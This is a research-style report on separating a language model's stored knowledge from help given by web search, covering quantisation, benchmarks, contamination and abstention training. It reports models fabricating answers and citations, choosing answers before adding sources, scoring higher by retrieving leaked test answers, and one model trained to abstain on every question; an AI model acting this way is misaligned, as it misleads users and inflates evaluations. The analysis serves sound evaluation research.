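A citation can make an outdated answer look more reliable than it is. Walters and colleagues asked open questions and requested a source. The cited page contradicted the answer in 27 of 33 citations for outdated answers and 6 of 694 for current ones, so a reader who opened the link would have caught most of the outdated answers. In a study that Walters and colleagues cite, Wallat and colleagues altered documents to test whether one open model had taken its answers from the pages it cited. In up to 57% of cases, the model seems to have chosen the answer first and added a source afterwards.

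*HalluHard* tests citations in longer conversations. It has 950 starting questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. Another language model writes two follow-up questions for each, so the model under test answers three times. Outside programming, the tested model must cite a source for its factual claims. A program then extracts individual claims, finds the cited sources, including full PDFs, and has a language model check whether they support the claims. For programming answers, the program checks whether the packages and functions exist.

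Fan and colleagues use "hallucination" more broadly than a false statement about the world. A true claim counts as an error if its source does not exist or does not support it. The figures below are therefore rates of unsupported claims for the first three subjects, and of responses with invented code elements for programming:

| Subject | GPT-5.2-thinking, without → with search | Claude Opus 4.5, without → with search |
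|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% → 35.6% | 44.8% → 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% → 52.6% | 84.0% → 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% → 48.8% | 85.6% → 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% → 15.8% | 25.7% → 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% → 38.2% | 60.0% → 30.2% |

With search, the average error rate in this table fell by 16 points for GPT-5.2-thinking and by 30 for Opus 4.5, and six of the eight individual rates fell. The other two rose by about 2 and 3 points, on samples of up to 1,500 legal claims and 600 programming responses, so chance could explain both increases. The evidence that search lowers errors is much stronger than the evidence that it raises them, but search did not clearly help with every subject.

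A model with search can still cite a real paper that does not support its claim. Search reduced faulty references proportionally more than unsupported claims. On the research questions, the share of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims with a faulty reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, while the share that the cited source did not support fell from 73.8% to 51.6%. For Opus 4.5, faulty references fell from 38.6% to 7.0% and unsupported claims from 83.9% to 29.5%.

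In one example from *HalluHard*, a model correctly named the paper that introduced the SimpleQA test but wrongly said that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper requires answers that do not change over time. Someone who checked only the title and authors would have missed the error. Fan and colleagues think part of the problem is that many research papers are PDFs, which the models could not open directly from the search results.

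Errors also carried over within conversations. In the subjects that required citations, the error rate generally rose with each turn. In those subjects, 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in the first answer reappeared later. The earlier answer stays in the prompt, where the model can use it much like a retrieved document.

The rates are approximate, because the automatic judge agreed with human reviewers on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim. Two human reviewers agreed on 92.5%. *HalluHard* is also designed to be difficult, so its high rates should not be taken as typical of simple lookups. On SimpleQA's short questions, GPT-5-thinking reached 95.1% accuracy with search.

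*HalluHard* mostly covers large models, and the only two it tested with search were large closed ones. Its open models, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2, are far too big for a laptop, and Fan and colleagues tested them without search because their online services did not offer it. The results therefore don't show how a small quantised model would do with the same tools. Without search, the hallucination rate averaged 85.1% for GPT-5-nano and 71.8% for the full GPT-5, which suggests that smaller models have more errors for search to correct.

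### Documents that do not contain the answer

A search can also return pages that are on the right subject but don't contain the answer. A page about a museum might mention that its building dates from 1905 without giving the year the museum was founded. The model should then search again or abstain, but it may give 1905 as the founding year.

Joren (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, separated questions whose documents contained enough information to answer them from questions whose documents did not. Large models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did well when the documents were sufficient, but when the documents were insufficient they often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining. Smaller models, including Gemma 2, often hallucinated or abstained even when the documents were sufficient. Better search results would therefore have helped the large models more reliably than the small ones.

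A small test from September 2026 suggests that models still fill gaps in this way. *Calling the AI bluff*, from Earn Honest Dollar, an online marketplace for AI agents, used 42 pairs of web pages. Only one page in each pair contained the requested detail, but both contained a misleading alternative, such as the date of the last update when the question asked for the publication date. On the pages without the detail, Qwen 3.8 27B made up an answer in 30 of 36 cases and Gemma 4 31B in 26 of 36. When the prompt also told them to leave missing fields empty and not to guess, the numbers fell to 7 and 13.

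Larger models had the same problem. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 30 invented answers to 6, almost the same as Qwen 3.8 27B. The marketplace ran each model only once per condition, so small differences between models mean little. It also reported no comparison between precisions.

Irrelevant text can cause a model to get a question wrong even when it can answer correctly without it. Pandey gave 4-bit models passages for questions they had already answered correctly without any passages. The 1.5-billion-parameter model then got 64% of them wrong with passages from an ordinary search and 57% wrong with passages that contained the answer. The difference between the two kinds of passage was not statistically significant for this model or a 3-billion-parameter one, but it was for the 7-billion-parameter model. Pandey concludes that added text distracts the smallest models whatever its quality.

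This conclusion is stronger than the evidence. A difference that is not statistically significant may still be real, and the 3-billion model's difference was close to significant (p = 0.07). The choice of questions also exaggerates the losses somewhat, because each model started at 100% on the questions it had answered correctly, and any change in its answers could only lower that score. Because the small models all ran at 4 bits, it is also impossible to tell from these results how much of the distraction came from their size and how much from rounding.

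### Long inputs and the missing tests of quantisation

The best evidence on quantisation comes from tests that give the same long text to the same model at different precisions. *Evaluating Quantized Large Language Models* (2024) used two tasks that resemble parts of a search: finding a value in a list of up to 16,000 tokens, and answering questions from several documents totalling up to 6,000 tokens. With 3-bit weights, Mixtral-8x7B and Vicuna-7B lost more accuracy on longer texts than on shorter ones. With 4-bit weights, most models stayed within 2% of their original accuracy at both lengths.

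Users can also quantise the key-value cache, which stores the model's calculations about the text so far. This saves a lot of memory when the prompt is long. But for texts of 4,000 tokens or more, most models were more sensitive to rounding the cache than to rounding the weights. To stay within the 2% limit, they generally needed an 8-bit cache for long texts, while 4 bits were enough for short ones. Compressing the cache to fit more search results into memory may therefore make the model worse at reading them.

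*Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* found much larger losses at 4 bits, up to 59% on tasks with long inputs. It tested five newer models from two families with five quantisation methods on about 9,700 examples, and the effect varied considerably between models. The older study's 2% figure is therefore not a safe assumption for a new model, especially with a different quantisation method or in a language other than English.

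These studies isolate the effect of quantisation, but they give the model the text directly. No study covered here runs the same model at 16 and 4 bits to see whether quantisation makes it skip more searches, write worse queries, open fewer pages or repeat an outdated answer more often. Wang and Bagci found that damaged models made formatting mistakes in function calls, which is one reason to expect more failed searches at low precision. The effect on conflicts between memory and evidence is harder to predict. Rounding might weaken the model's memory of Newcastle, making it easier for the page to change the answer, or it might weaken the model's ability to read the page that names Barcelona.

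## How to measure the model's knowledge apart from the help of search

A model with a search tool can answer a question correctly from memory, by searching or by guessing, and a single accuracy figure doesn't separate the three. Two models can therefore have similar scores but very different amounts of knowledge. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study of models that search the web repeatedly before answering, gives an example from BrowseComp, a set of questions designed to need long searches. With search, MiniMax M2.5 got 73.0% of them right in at least one of four attempts, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 69.8%. Without tools, MiniMax M2.5 got 44.5% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 20.4%.

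Reports on small models sometimes omit the closed-book score. *Jan-nano Technical Report* (Dao and Vu, 2025) describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained to look facts up instead of storing them. With search, its best version answered 83.2% of SimpleQA correctly. The results table lists this figure in the same column as 52.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no search. The original Qwen3-4B scored 59.2% with search, so the training helped. But the table has no closed-book score for either 4-billion-parameter model, so readers can't tell how much of the 83.2% came from the weights. The report also links to quantised GGUF builds but gives no scores for them.

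### The same questions under four conditions

To separate the model's knowledge from the help it gets, a tester can ask the same questions under four conditions:

| Condition | What the model gets | What the score depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | The question alone | Recall and willingness to guess |
| Frozen retrieval | The same saved search results for every model | Choosing and reading pages, plus recall |
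| Live search | A working search tool | All of the above, plus the decision to search, the queries and the state of the web that day |
| Failed search | An error, an empty list or pages without the answer | Whether the model uses what it knows, abstains or guesses |

The tester runs each condition twice, once with the 16-bit model and once with the build that people download, for a total of eight runs. The questions, sampling settings and limits on answer length stay the same throughout. Walters and colleagues used frozen retrieval to compare models, and it also works for comparing two builds of one model.

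A further run with the right page already in the prompt shows the best score that search could plausibly give. *Quantization Enables Private Dense Retrieval against Malicious Service Providers* compares losses from quantising the search component with the gap between this score and the closed-book score. That gap was 23 to 49 points across the paper's three tests, so a loss of 2 points is about 9% of the smallest gap and 4% of the largest.

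Testers often leave out cases where the search fails, although a model can do worse in those cases than with no search at all. *LiveBrowseComp* gave six models a search tool whose document collection no longer contained any page supporting the right answer. On average, the models got 6.2% of questions right in at least one of four attempts, compared with 26.1% closed-book. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

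The researchers conclude that the models use search mainly to confirm their own guesses and struggle when it finds no support. But the instructions may explain part of the drop. The closed-book prompt told the models to make their best guess when uncertain, while the standard search prompt warned against unsupported speculation, so some models may have withheld answers they knew. The published scores count only right answers, so they cannot show how often this happened.

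Each run should therefore count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. Pandey scored only exact matches, then sorted the failures. Some were refusals or hedged replies, which are unhelpful but not false. When the models had a passage containing the answer and still failed, these replies made up 20% of the failures for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 7% for the 3-billion model and 24% for the 7-billion model.

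Closed-book counts also show whether groups of questions differ before the model reads a page. *CLADE* (2026), a study of incomplete evidence, groups medical questions by whether the accompanying page names the specific item, mentions only its wider family, or says nothing about it. Without a page, Qwen2.5-7B declined 32% of the questions in the second group and 59% of those in the third. Comparing only the answers given with pages would have attributed this difference to the pages, so the study subtracts each group's closed-book result from its result with a page. The smallest model tested, Qwen2.5-0.5B, declined fewer than 4% of questions closed-book and between 8% and 21% with a page.

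### The measures, with an example

Three measures cover most of what these runs can show:

search lift = accuracy with search − closed-book accuracy

right only with search = share of questions that the model gets right with search but not closed-book

quantisation loss = accuracy at 16 bits − accuracy of the build, under the same condition

The search lift and the share of questions right only with search differ because search can also turn right answers into wrong ones. A question that the model gets right closed-book but wrong with search lowers the lift but does not affect the share.

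The following numbers are invented. They show right answers per 1,000 questions:

| Version | Closed-book | With search | Search lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 300 | 860 | 560 |
| 4-bit | 270 | 850 | 580 |
| Quantisation loss | 30 | 10 | |

Someone who tested only with search would see a loss of 10 answers in 1,000 and might reasonably ignore it. The closed-book loss is still 30, a tenth of what the original model could answer, because search does not restore anything in the weights. Users will encounter that larger loss whenever the program does not search.

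The 4-bit version also has the larger search lift, by 20 answers, because it started from a lower score. A large lift can mean that the model searches well, knows little, or both, so it is not a sign of a better model.

A count of individual questions gives a fuller picture. In the same invented example, it might look like this:

| Result on the question | 16-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Right both ways | 288 | 255 |
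| Right only with search | 572 | 595 |
| Right only closed-book | 12 | 15 |
| Right neither way | 128 | 135 |

The 4-bit version depends on search for 595 of its 850 right answers, or 70%, compared with 67% for the original. Search also turned 15 of its right answers into wrong ones, so its search lift is 595 minus 15, or 580.

Even this table can overstate how much search helps, because a model that picks its words at random may fail a question closed-book and get it right on the next attempt without help. Asking every closed-book question several times reduces the problem. It also helps to sort the questions into known and unknown with one closed-book run and use a second for the comparison, which avoids the bias that exaggerated the losses in Pandey's tests.

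When a model answers correctly with search, it is also necessary to check whether the page supports the answer. In *Faithfulness Is Not Free*, Asad, Bilal and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B while compressing the key-value cache for retrieved documents. Almost nothing changed at 8 bits, but at 4 bits accuracy fell, and some answers stayed correct but were no longer supported by the documents. Among correct answers whose support changed, more than 90% became less well supported. That percentage does not show how many answers were affected, but it shows that accuracy alone can miss a change in how the model uses its sources.

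### Counting answers lost and gained

A tester should compare the two versions question by question, because a small net loss can result from many lost answers and nearly as many gained ones. This comparison also makes a real loss easier to detect, because both versions answer the same questions.

The usual method is McNemar's test, which ignores the questions on which both versions are right or both are wrong:

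statistic = (lost − gained)² / (lost + gained)

If quantisation were as likely to lose an answer as to gain one, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Suppose the net loss of 30 closed-book answers in the example comes from 45 lost and 15 gained. The statistic is 30²/60, or 15, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Suppose that with search, the build lost 35 answers and gained 25. The statistic is then 10²/60, or about 1.7, which chance could easily produce.

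An analysis that treated the two closed-book scores as separate samples would not distinguish the loss from chance. With 1,000 questions each, the margin of error on the difference between 30% and 27% is about 4 percentage points, which is larger than the 3-point difference.

*The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* tests quantised search components. With the simplest rounding method, 106 right answers became wrong and 70 wrong ones became right, which gives a McNemar statistic of 7.4. With a variant of GPTQ, accuracy stayed at 42.7%, although 65 right answers became wrong and 64 wrong ones became right. McNemar's test would find no significant difference in the second case, so researchers should publish both counts along with the test result.

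The number of questions needed depends on how small a loss the tester wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting it,

questions needed ≈ 7.8 × share of questions lost or gained / (net loss)².

In the example, 6% of answers changed between right and wrong. Detecting the closed-book loss of 3 percentage points takes about 520 questions, while detecting the 1-point loss with search takes about 4,700. A test of 1,000 questions is therefore large enough to detect this build's loss of knowledge, but too small to detect its loss of accuracy with search.

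Some changes in a model's answers have nothing to do with quantisation. Running the 16-bit model twice shows how many answers change through random sampling alone. Sathyanarayanan and Xu also compared every model they loaded with a recorded full-precision score before starting a test, which is a simple way to catch a faulty set-up. A tester who compares many builds should also set a stricter significance threshold. Pandey made 24 comparisons and accepted a difference only if its p-value was below 0.002, instead of the usual 0.05.

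### FACTS: separate scores for recall and search

Google's FACTS benchmark tests recall and search separately. The recall part is closed-book and contains 2,104 questions about things that many people look up, such as the rapper Kevin Abstract's home town or the boiling point of triphosgene (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025, *The FACTS Leaderboard*). Three people checked each answer, and every answer appears in Wikipedia, so models have probably seen it in training.

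The search part contains 1,884 other questions, most of which need several steps. One is about the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*. Every model uses the same search service, Brave, and the same tool description. About half the questions in each part are private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them.

The figures below come from late 2025. Wrong answers are all those that were neither right nor abstentions, including a few that the automatic grader could not classify.

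| Model | Closed-book: right | Wrong | Abstained | With search: right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76% | 22% | 1% | 84% | 12% | 4% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 31% | 13% | 78% | 13% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31% | 56% | 14% | 73% | 10% | 17% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16% | 16% | 68% | 68% | 10% | 23% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 16% | 70% | 14% | 67% | 12% | 21% |

GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast had almost the same accuracy in both the closed-book and search parts, and they gave similar numbers of wrong answers with search. In the closed-book part, Grok 4 Fast gave more than four times as many wrong answers as GPT-5 mini, because it guessed where GPT-5 mini usually abstained. A test with search alone would not have shown this difference.

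The two parts use different questions, so the gap between a model's two scores (52 points for GPT-5 mini) combines the benefit of search with any difference in difficulty. Running the search questions again without the tool would isolate the benefit of search. Closed-book scores on those questions would probably be low, since the researchers removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without search.

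FACTS is also a poor test of small open models. Cheng and colleagues kept a closed-book question only if five strong open models had all failed it. Many small models would therefore score close to zero at any precision, which would make it hard to measure how much knowledge quantisation removed. The published table covers only closed models, which users reach through an online service, and does not compare precisions.

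### SimpleQA Verified: forced guesses and free choice

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) is a better starting point for a closed-book comparison, although it too is hard for small models. Haas and colleagues cut OpenAI's original 4,326 questions to 1,000. They removed near-duplicates, including most of the 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and corrected or dropped questions whose sources disagreed. They also balanced the topics and kept questions that were difficult for leading models.

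Models with tools score almost perfectly on this test, so Haas and colleagues recommend it only for measuring what a model can answer from its weights. Without tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 55.3% right in September 2025, the highest accuracy at the time. Two of the smaller commercial models, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, both got 10.2%. GPT-5 Nano abstained on 57.8% of questions and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on 16.0%. Their hallucination rates, meaning wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly, were therefore about 36% and 82%.

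A model that scores 10.2% has few correct answers to lose. A build that forgot a tenth of them would still score 9.2%, a difference that readers could easily dismiss. For small models, a test needs easy and moderately hard questions as well, as in Li's seven tiers. A test like WikiProfile can then help to show whether a build has lost a fact or only fails to recall it.

Whether a model should be allowed to abstain depends on what the test is meant to measure. The research organisation Epoch AI runs its own version of SimpleQA Verified, described on its *SimpleQA Verified* page. Since 27 August 2026, it has told models that there is no penalty for being wrong and asked for their single best guess. With the earlier prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. The models that Epoch AI retested declined an average of 15% of questions with the earlier prompt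 and under 1% with the new one.

Forcing an answer gives a fairer measure of knowledge, because a model that declines 82% of questions cannot score above 18%, however much it knows. Declined questions could also distort a comparison of builds, since a 4-bit version that became more cautious would seem to have forgotten facts it still knew. But forced answers don't show how the model behaves when a user asks an ordinary question. The closed-book run is therefore worth doing twice, once with a required guess to measure knowledge and once with an ordinary prompt to measure the hallucination rate.

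Haas and colleagues use a measure called F1, which is slightly kinder to caution than plain accuracy. It is the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted ones, and it simplifies to

F1 = 2 × share right / (1 + share attempted).

GPT-5 Nano's F1 is 2 × 0.102/1.422, or 14.4%, while that of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is 11.1%. F1 gives only a small reward for abstaining, though, because an extra guess raises the score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. For GPT-5 Nano, that threshold is 7.2%. F1 therefore rewards less reliable guesses from weaker models, so separate counts of right, wrong and abstained answers are more informative.

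The grader can introduce errors of its own. With OpenAI's original grading prompt, the grader marked an answer of 2,111,532 visitors to Edinburgh Castle wrong because the reference figure was 2,111,578. Haas and colleagues added an acceptable range to such questions. They also count a reply that lists several candidates without choosing one as an abstention, so a model cannot earn a point by naming every plausible year. If quantisation makes a model's answers longer or vaguer, an unclear grading rule could make that look like a change in knowledge. The same grader should mark the quantised and unquantised versions without being told which is which.

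### LiveBrowseComp: questions that need a search

*LiveBrowseComp* takes the opposite approach, with a test designed to make stored knowledge useless. Its 335 questions depend on facts published in the 90 days before the researchers built the test, around May 2026. The researchers took these facts from continuously updated records of news, films, games, software flaws, sports and earthquakes, and left out events that had received worldwide attention.

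One question describes a short film through clues about its theme and its two production companies. One of the companies shares its name with a budgeting method that starts each cycle from zero. The answer is *Where do I go from Here?*, an eight-minute documentary from March 2026. Other people then checked each question and rejected it if older pages could replace all the recent evidence, or if any of three testers solved it within 30 minutes.

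All 11 models scored below 2% on the new questions without search. With search, their average accuracy over four attempts ranged from 28.0% for MiniMax M2.5 to 43.2% for GPT-5.4, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. People found the two sets about equally hard, solving 31% of the new questions and 30% of those in BrowseComp. This supports the view that stored knowledge had raised the models' BrowseComp scores.

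The order of the models changed too. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest BrowseComp score of the seven open models but the second-highest on the new questions. GLM-5.1 went from first to third.

In tests on BrowseComp questions with a fixed document collection, more than half of the models' search queries contained key information that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a search result. When a search returned a page supporting the answer, the four models examined used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. This is what one would expect from a model that guesses first and then looks for confirmation.

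Closed-book scores are too low for the test to measure how many facts quantisation removes, but the test could show whether quantisation harms searching, reading or reasoning. If a 4-bit build scored lower than the original on these questions with search, forgotten answers could hardly be the reason, because the original knew few of the answers to begin with. Nobody has yet published that comparison. The smallest open model tested has 230 billion parameters, far too many for a laptop.

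The 90-day limit is also measured from when the test was built, not from when someone uses it. By December 2026 the newest of these facts were about six months old, and recent models may have trained on some of them. A closed-book run with each new model would show whether the questions still require a search.

### Leaked answers and a changing web

A search tool can find the test itself, because many test sets are public on Hugging Face, often with their answers. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) checked the sources retrieved by three of Perplexity's search products. The products had found copies of the test for about 3% of questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and about 1% of those in SimpleQA. When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%.

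On SimpleQA, leaks of that kind could add at most about one point to a score, which is small compared with the typical gain from search. But Han and colleagues looked for copies on only one site. Accuracy also fell when they limited the search to pages from before each test's release, which suggests that later pages on other sites had helped.

Contamination can be much worse in older tests. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied Tongyi DeepResearch, a search model built on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. For nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, the model could find the question and its answer together, because exam-preparation sites and forums had copied them widely.

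The study also ran the same questions with and without search, which few studies of models this small have done:

| Test | Closed-book | With search | Search lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 89.0% | 91.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (medical) | 92.0% | 94.9% | 2.9 |
| Medbullets | 73.2% | 76.2% | 3.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (149 questions) | 15.4% | 24.8% | 9.4 |
| MedXpertQA | 28.5% | 40.6% | 12.2 |
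| MedMCQA | 72.5% | 87.3% | 14.9 |

Search raised accuracy most on MedMCQA, the test with the most leaked answers. Leaks probably don't explain all of that gain, because accuracy was even higher, at 90.2%, on MedMCQA questions for which the searches never returned a site known to host the test. Search also raised accuracy by 12 points on MedXpertQA, which had few leaked answers. The gain on MedMCQA is best treated as an upper limit on how much search helped without leaked answers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4% on the questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

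Private or newly written questions protect best against leaks. It also helps to block known copies of the test questions and to publish the search logs so that others can look for them. Before the first run with frozen retrieval, a tester can remove any saved page that contains a test question.

Live results also change from day to day. If a tester runs the 16-bit model in March and the 4-bit build in June, a new web page could hide a loss in accuracy or make one appear where there is none. Running both versions on the same day, alternating between them question by question, avoids most of this problem. The saved results can then serve as the frozen set for later builds. They need checking too, because they can't test how well a model reads if they don't contain the answers. Pandey prepared 500 questions about obscure subjects but had to drop them because the searches found none of the answers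 in the document collection.

The search software affects the score as much as the web does. Dao and Vu left known faults in their tool and estimated that fixing them could raise Jan-nano's score from 83.2% to above 85%. They also found that an 8-billion-parameter model scored 62.2% on a tenth of SimpleQA, while a 4-billion model scored 71.0%. Their published logs show that the larger model had added date filters that removed the relevant results, an error that could be mistaken for a lack of knowledge from the score alone.

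### What a model card should state

Because model cards usually report only the full-precision model, the score on the card may belong to a model that few laptop users run. A useful card would state:

- the exact file tested, including who made it, its format, its average bits per weight, any importance matrix and the precision of the key-value cache
- right answers, wrong answers and abstentions closed-book, for the 16-bit model and for each common build, on the same open questions
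- how many of the original's right answers each build lost, and how many new ones it gained
- the same counts with frozen retrieval, with live search and with a failed search
- the search service, the dates of the live runs, the number of results per search and any blocked sites
- the wording of the prompt, including whether it allowed abstention, and the method of grading

If a developer can add only one result, it should be the closed-book result for the default download, which for many users is Q4_K_M. Sathyanarayanan and Xu similarly recommend publishing a knowledge-heavy test next to perplexity. Generating 1,000 answers of 50 tokens each takes only about 12 minutes at 72 tokens per second, the speed listed in llama.cpp's documentation for Llama 3.1 8B in Q4_K_M.

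Other groups make many of the quantised versions that people download, so developers could also publish the 16-bit model's answer to every question. Anyone who quantises the model would then need to run only the new version to count the correct answers lost.

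## Ways to reduce the errors, and whether search counts as a fix

The remedy for a wrong answer depends on where the error arises, which closed-book and search tests show. Developers can train more facts into the weights, preserve more of them during quantisation, or teach the model to abstain or search better. Someone who downloads a finished model has fewer options, mainly choosing the model, build, prompt and search software.

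### More facts in the weights

The most direct remedy is to train the model on the facts it lacks, but training repeatedly on the same documents works badly. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had the model write its own study material. For each document, the model proposed ways to study it, such as a timeline or a set of quiz questions, and applied each one. The researchers then trained the model on the resulting text.

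They tested this on 3,449 SimpleQA questions with answers in Wikipedia, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the pages that contained those answers:

| Training on the answer pages | Right, closed-book |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Repeating the pages | 16% |
| Paraphrases | 26% |
| Generated questions and answers | 48% |
| Active Reading | 66% |

The untrained model also scored 66% when the prompt contained the right page. Llama 3.1 70B scored 91% with the page, so a stronger model could get much more from the same text. The gap between Active Reading and supplying the text was larger on FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings. Active Reading scored 27%, while the untrained 8-billion-parameter model scored 44% with the right document and the 70-billion-parameter model scored 57%.

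These results also depended on knowing which pages to study. The answer pages make up about 0.1% of Wikipedia, and adding 15 times as many other pages lowered the score substantially. To cover all six million articles, Lin and colleagues raised the learning rate, mixed in much more ordinary text and trained on 8 trillion tokens in total. Accuracy on all of SimpleQA rose from 7.3% to 23.5%, above the 17.1% of Llama's 405-billion-parameter model. On TriviaQA, which has more familiar questions, accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 68.5%, below the larger model's 82.7%.

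Extra training can therefore improve a small model's recall of rare facts, even though Li found no such improvement over time among released models. But about 80% of SimpleQA's questions have answers in Wikipedia, so the trained model still missed most of the facts it had studied. Few developers could afford that much training, and the model would need retraining as facts changed. Active Reading looks more practical for a small, stable set of documents. Storing more facts in the same weights may also make the model more sensitive to rounding errors, so a 4-bit build would need its own closed-book test.

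### Fewer facts lost to rounding

A user can avoid most quantisation losses by downloading a higher-precision build. In Migdał's tests of a 27-billion-parameter model, builds with 5 bits or more scored as well as the original. Going from 4 bits to 5 takes about a quarter more memory and can restore at most what rounding removed, which was about 25 answers per 1,000 for the best 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B in Wang and colleagues' tests. If memory is the limit, a larger model at 4 bits usually recalls more than a smaller one at 16 bits.

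Developers can also use quantisation-aware training, which recent studies have applied mainly to reasoning at 2 and 3 bits. In the usual method, the quantised model learns to match the original's probabilities on a fixed set of responses. When the quantised model later writes its own text, an early mistake can lead to text unlike those responses, and the mismatch grows as it writes more. *Right On Q* (Zheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the quantised model on responses it writes itself, with the original model correcting its probabilities. For Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, this gave the highest average score on nine benchmarks, with the largest gains in long reasoning.

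No published study seems to measure how many facts such training restores. *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?* (2026) tests mathematics, programming and science questions, and part of its training uses about 94,000 mathematics problems. Such training may restore some facts, because some of these methods reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, which closely tracked factual scores in Migdał's tests. However, training on mathematics mainly reduces the divergence on mathematical text, which may never include facts such as a museum's founding year.

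### Abstention training and its price

Training can also change what a model does when it lacks a fact. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a right answer a reward of 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. Suppose a model tries a question twice, abstaining once and answering wrongly once. A reward based only on whether the answer is right gives both attempts the same score, so training favours neither. With three rewards, the abstention scores above the average of the two, so training reinforces it. If most attempts are right, an abstention scores below average and training discourages it.

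Wei and colleagues tested this on four sets of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents. The table gives the averages:

| Model | Documents | Abstention training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | No | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | Yes | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | No | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | Yes | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
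| Qwen2.5-7B | No | No | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | Yes | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | No | 38.6% | 46.5% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | Yes | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% |

Abstention training cut wrong answers by more than 60% in all four comparisons, but it also reduced right answers by up to 4 points. Documents alone did not reduce Llama's wrong answers. They helped it answer more questions correctly, but it also abstained less often.

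The price was higher when Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, trained the same Llama model on Natural Questions, again without documents:

| Training reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Right answers only | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% |
| Three rewards, as in TruthRL | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

Early in training, many groups of attempts contain abstentions and wrong answers but no right ones, so the three-way reward pushes the model towards abstaining before it has learned to recall more. In one run, the model abstained on every question, so all its attempts earned the same reward and it stopped learning.

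KARL rewards an abstention only if none of the model's attempts at that question is right. If at least one is right, it penalises an abstention as much as a wrong answer. To encourage recall, it rewards only right answers on half of the data in the first stage of training.

The KARL model still gave 13.6 points fewer right answers than the model that always answered. Some of the missing answers were probably lucky guesses, but the user loses them all the same. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer is worth one point and a wrong one costs c points, the scores per 100 questions are:

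always answering: 56.3 − 43.7c

KARL: 42.7 − 16.7c

three rewards: 34.9 − 11.5c

Always answering is best if c is below about 0.5, KARL is best between about 0.5 and 1.5, and the more cautious three-way reward is best above 1.5. A quiz game might fall in the first range and medical questions in the last.

These models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, but smaller ones can also learn to abstain. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trained Qwen3-1.7B to do so on logic puzzles. It also found that leading models rarely abstained even when a wrong answer carried a penalty of 100, and attributed this to training habits rather than a lack of ability. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to decline unanswerable questions and explain what information was missing. On those questions it was competitive with the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Neither result shows that a model this small can detect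 whether it has stored a particular date.

People who cannot retrain a model can change its prompt or add a separate check. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) tested both on three older OpenAI models. Telling GPT-4o mini to abstain when it lacked enough evidence cut its unsupported answers from 19 in 50 to none, but the model then refused one of the ten answerable questions. On 100 questions with no supporting text, GPT-3.5 Turbo followed the instruction only 62 times, while a program that compared repeated answers blocked all 100. But the program needs several answers to each question, and it let through seven of ten GPT-4o mini answers when two sources disagreed. The classifier that Nguyen and colleagues built from a model's internal signals also requires no change to the weights.

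### Search during pretraining

Most developers teach a model to search only after pretraining. In *Search From the Start*, Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026) instead add searches to the pretraining text, a method they call Search-Native Pretraining. A helper model marks places where a search might be useful, such as after "Dante Alighieri was born in". It writes each query using only the words before that point, which keeps it from copying the answer. A program then runs the query on a collection of 134 million web documents, discards results that share too few words with the text that follows, and inserts the rest before the text continues with "May 1265".

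The new model then learns to predict the original text and the queries, but not the search results. This gives it practice in writing queries and using the results, and reduces its need to memorise the date.

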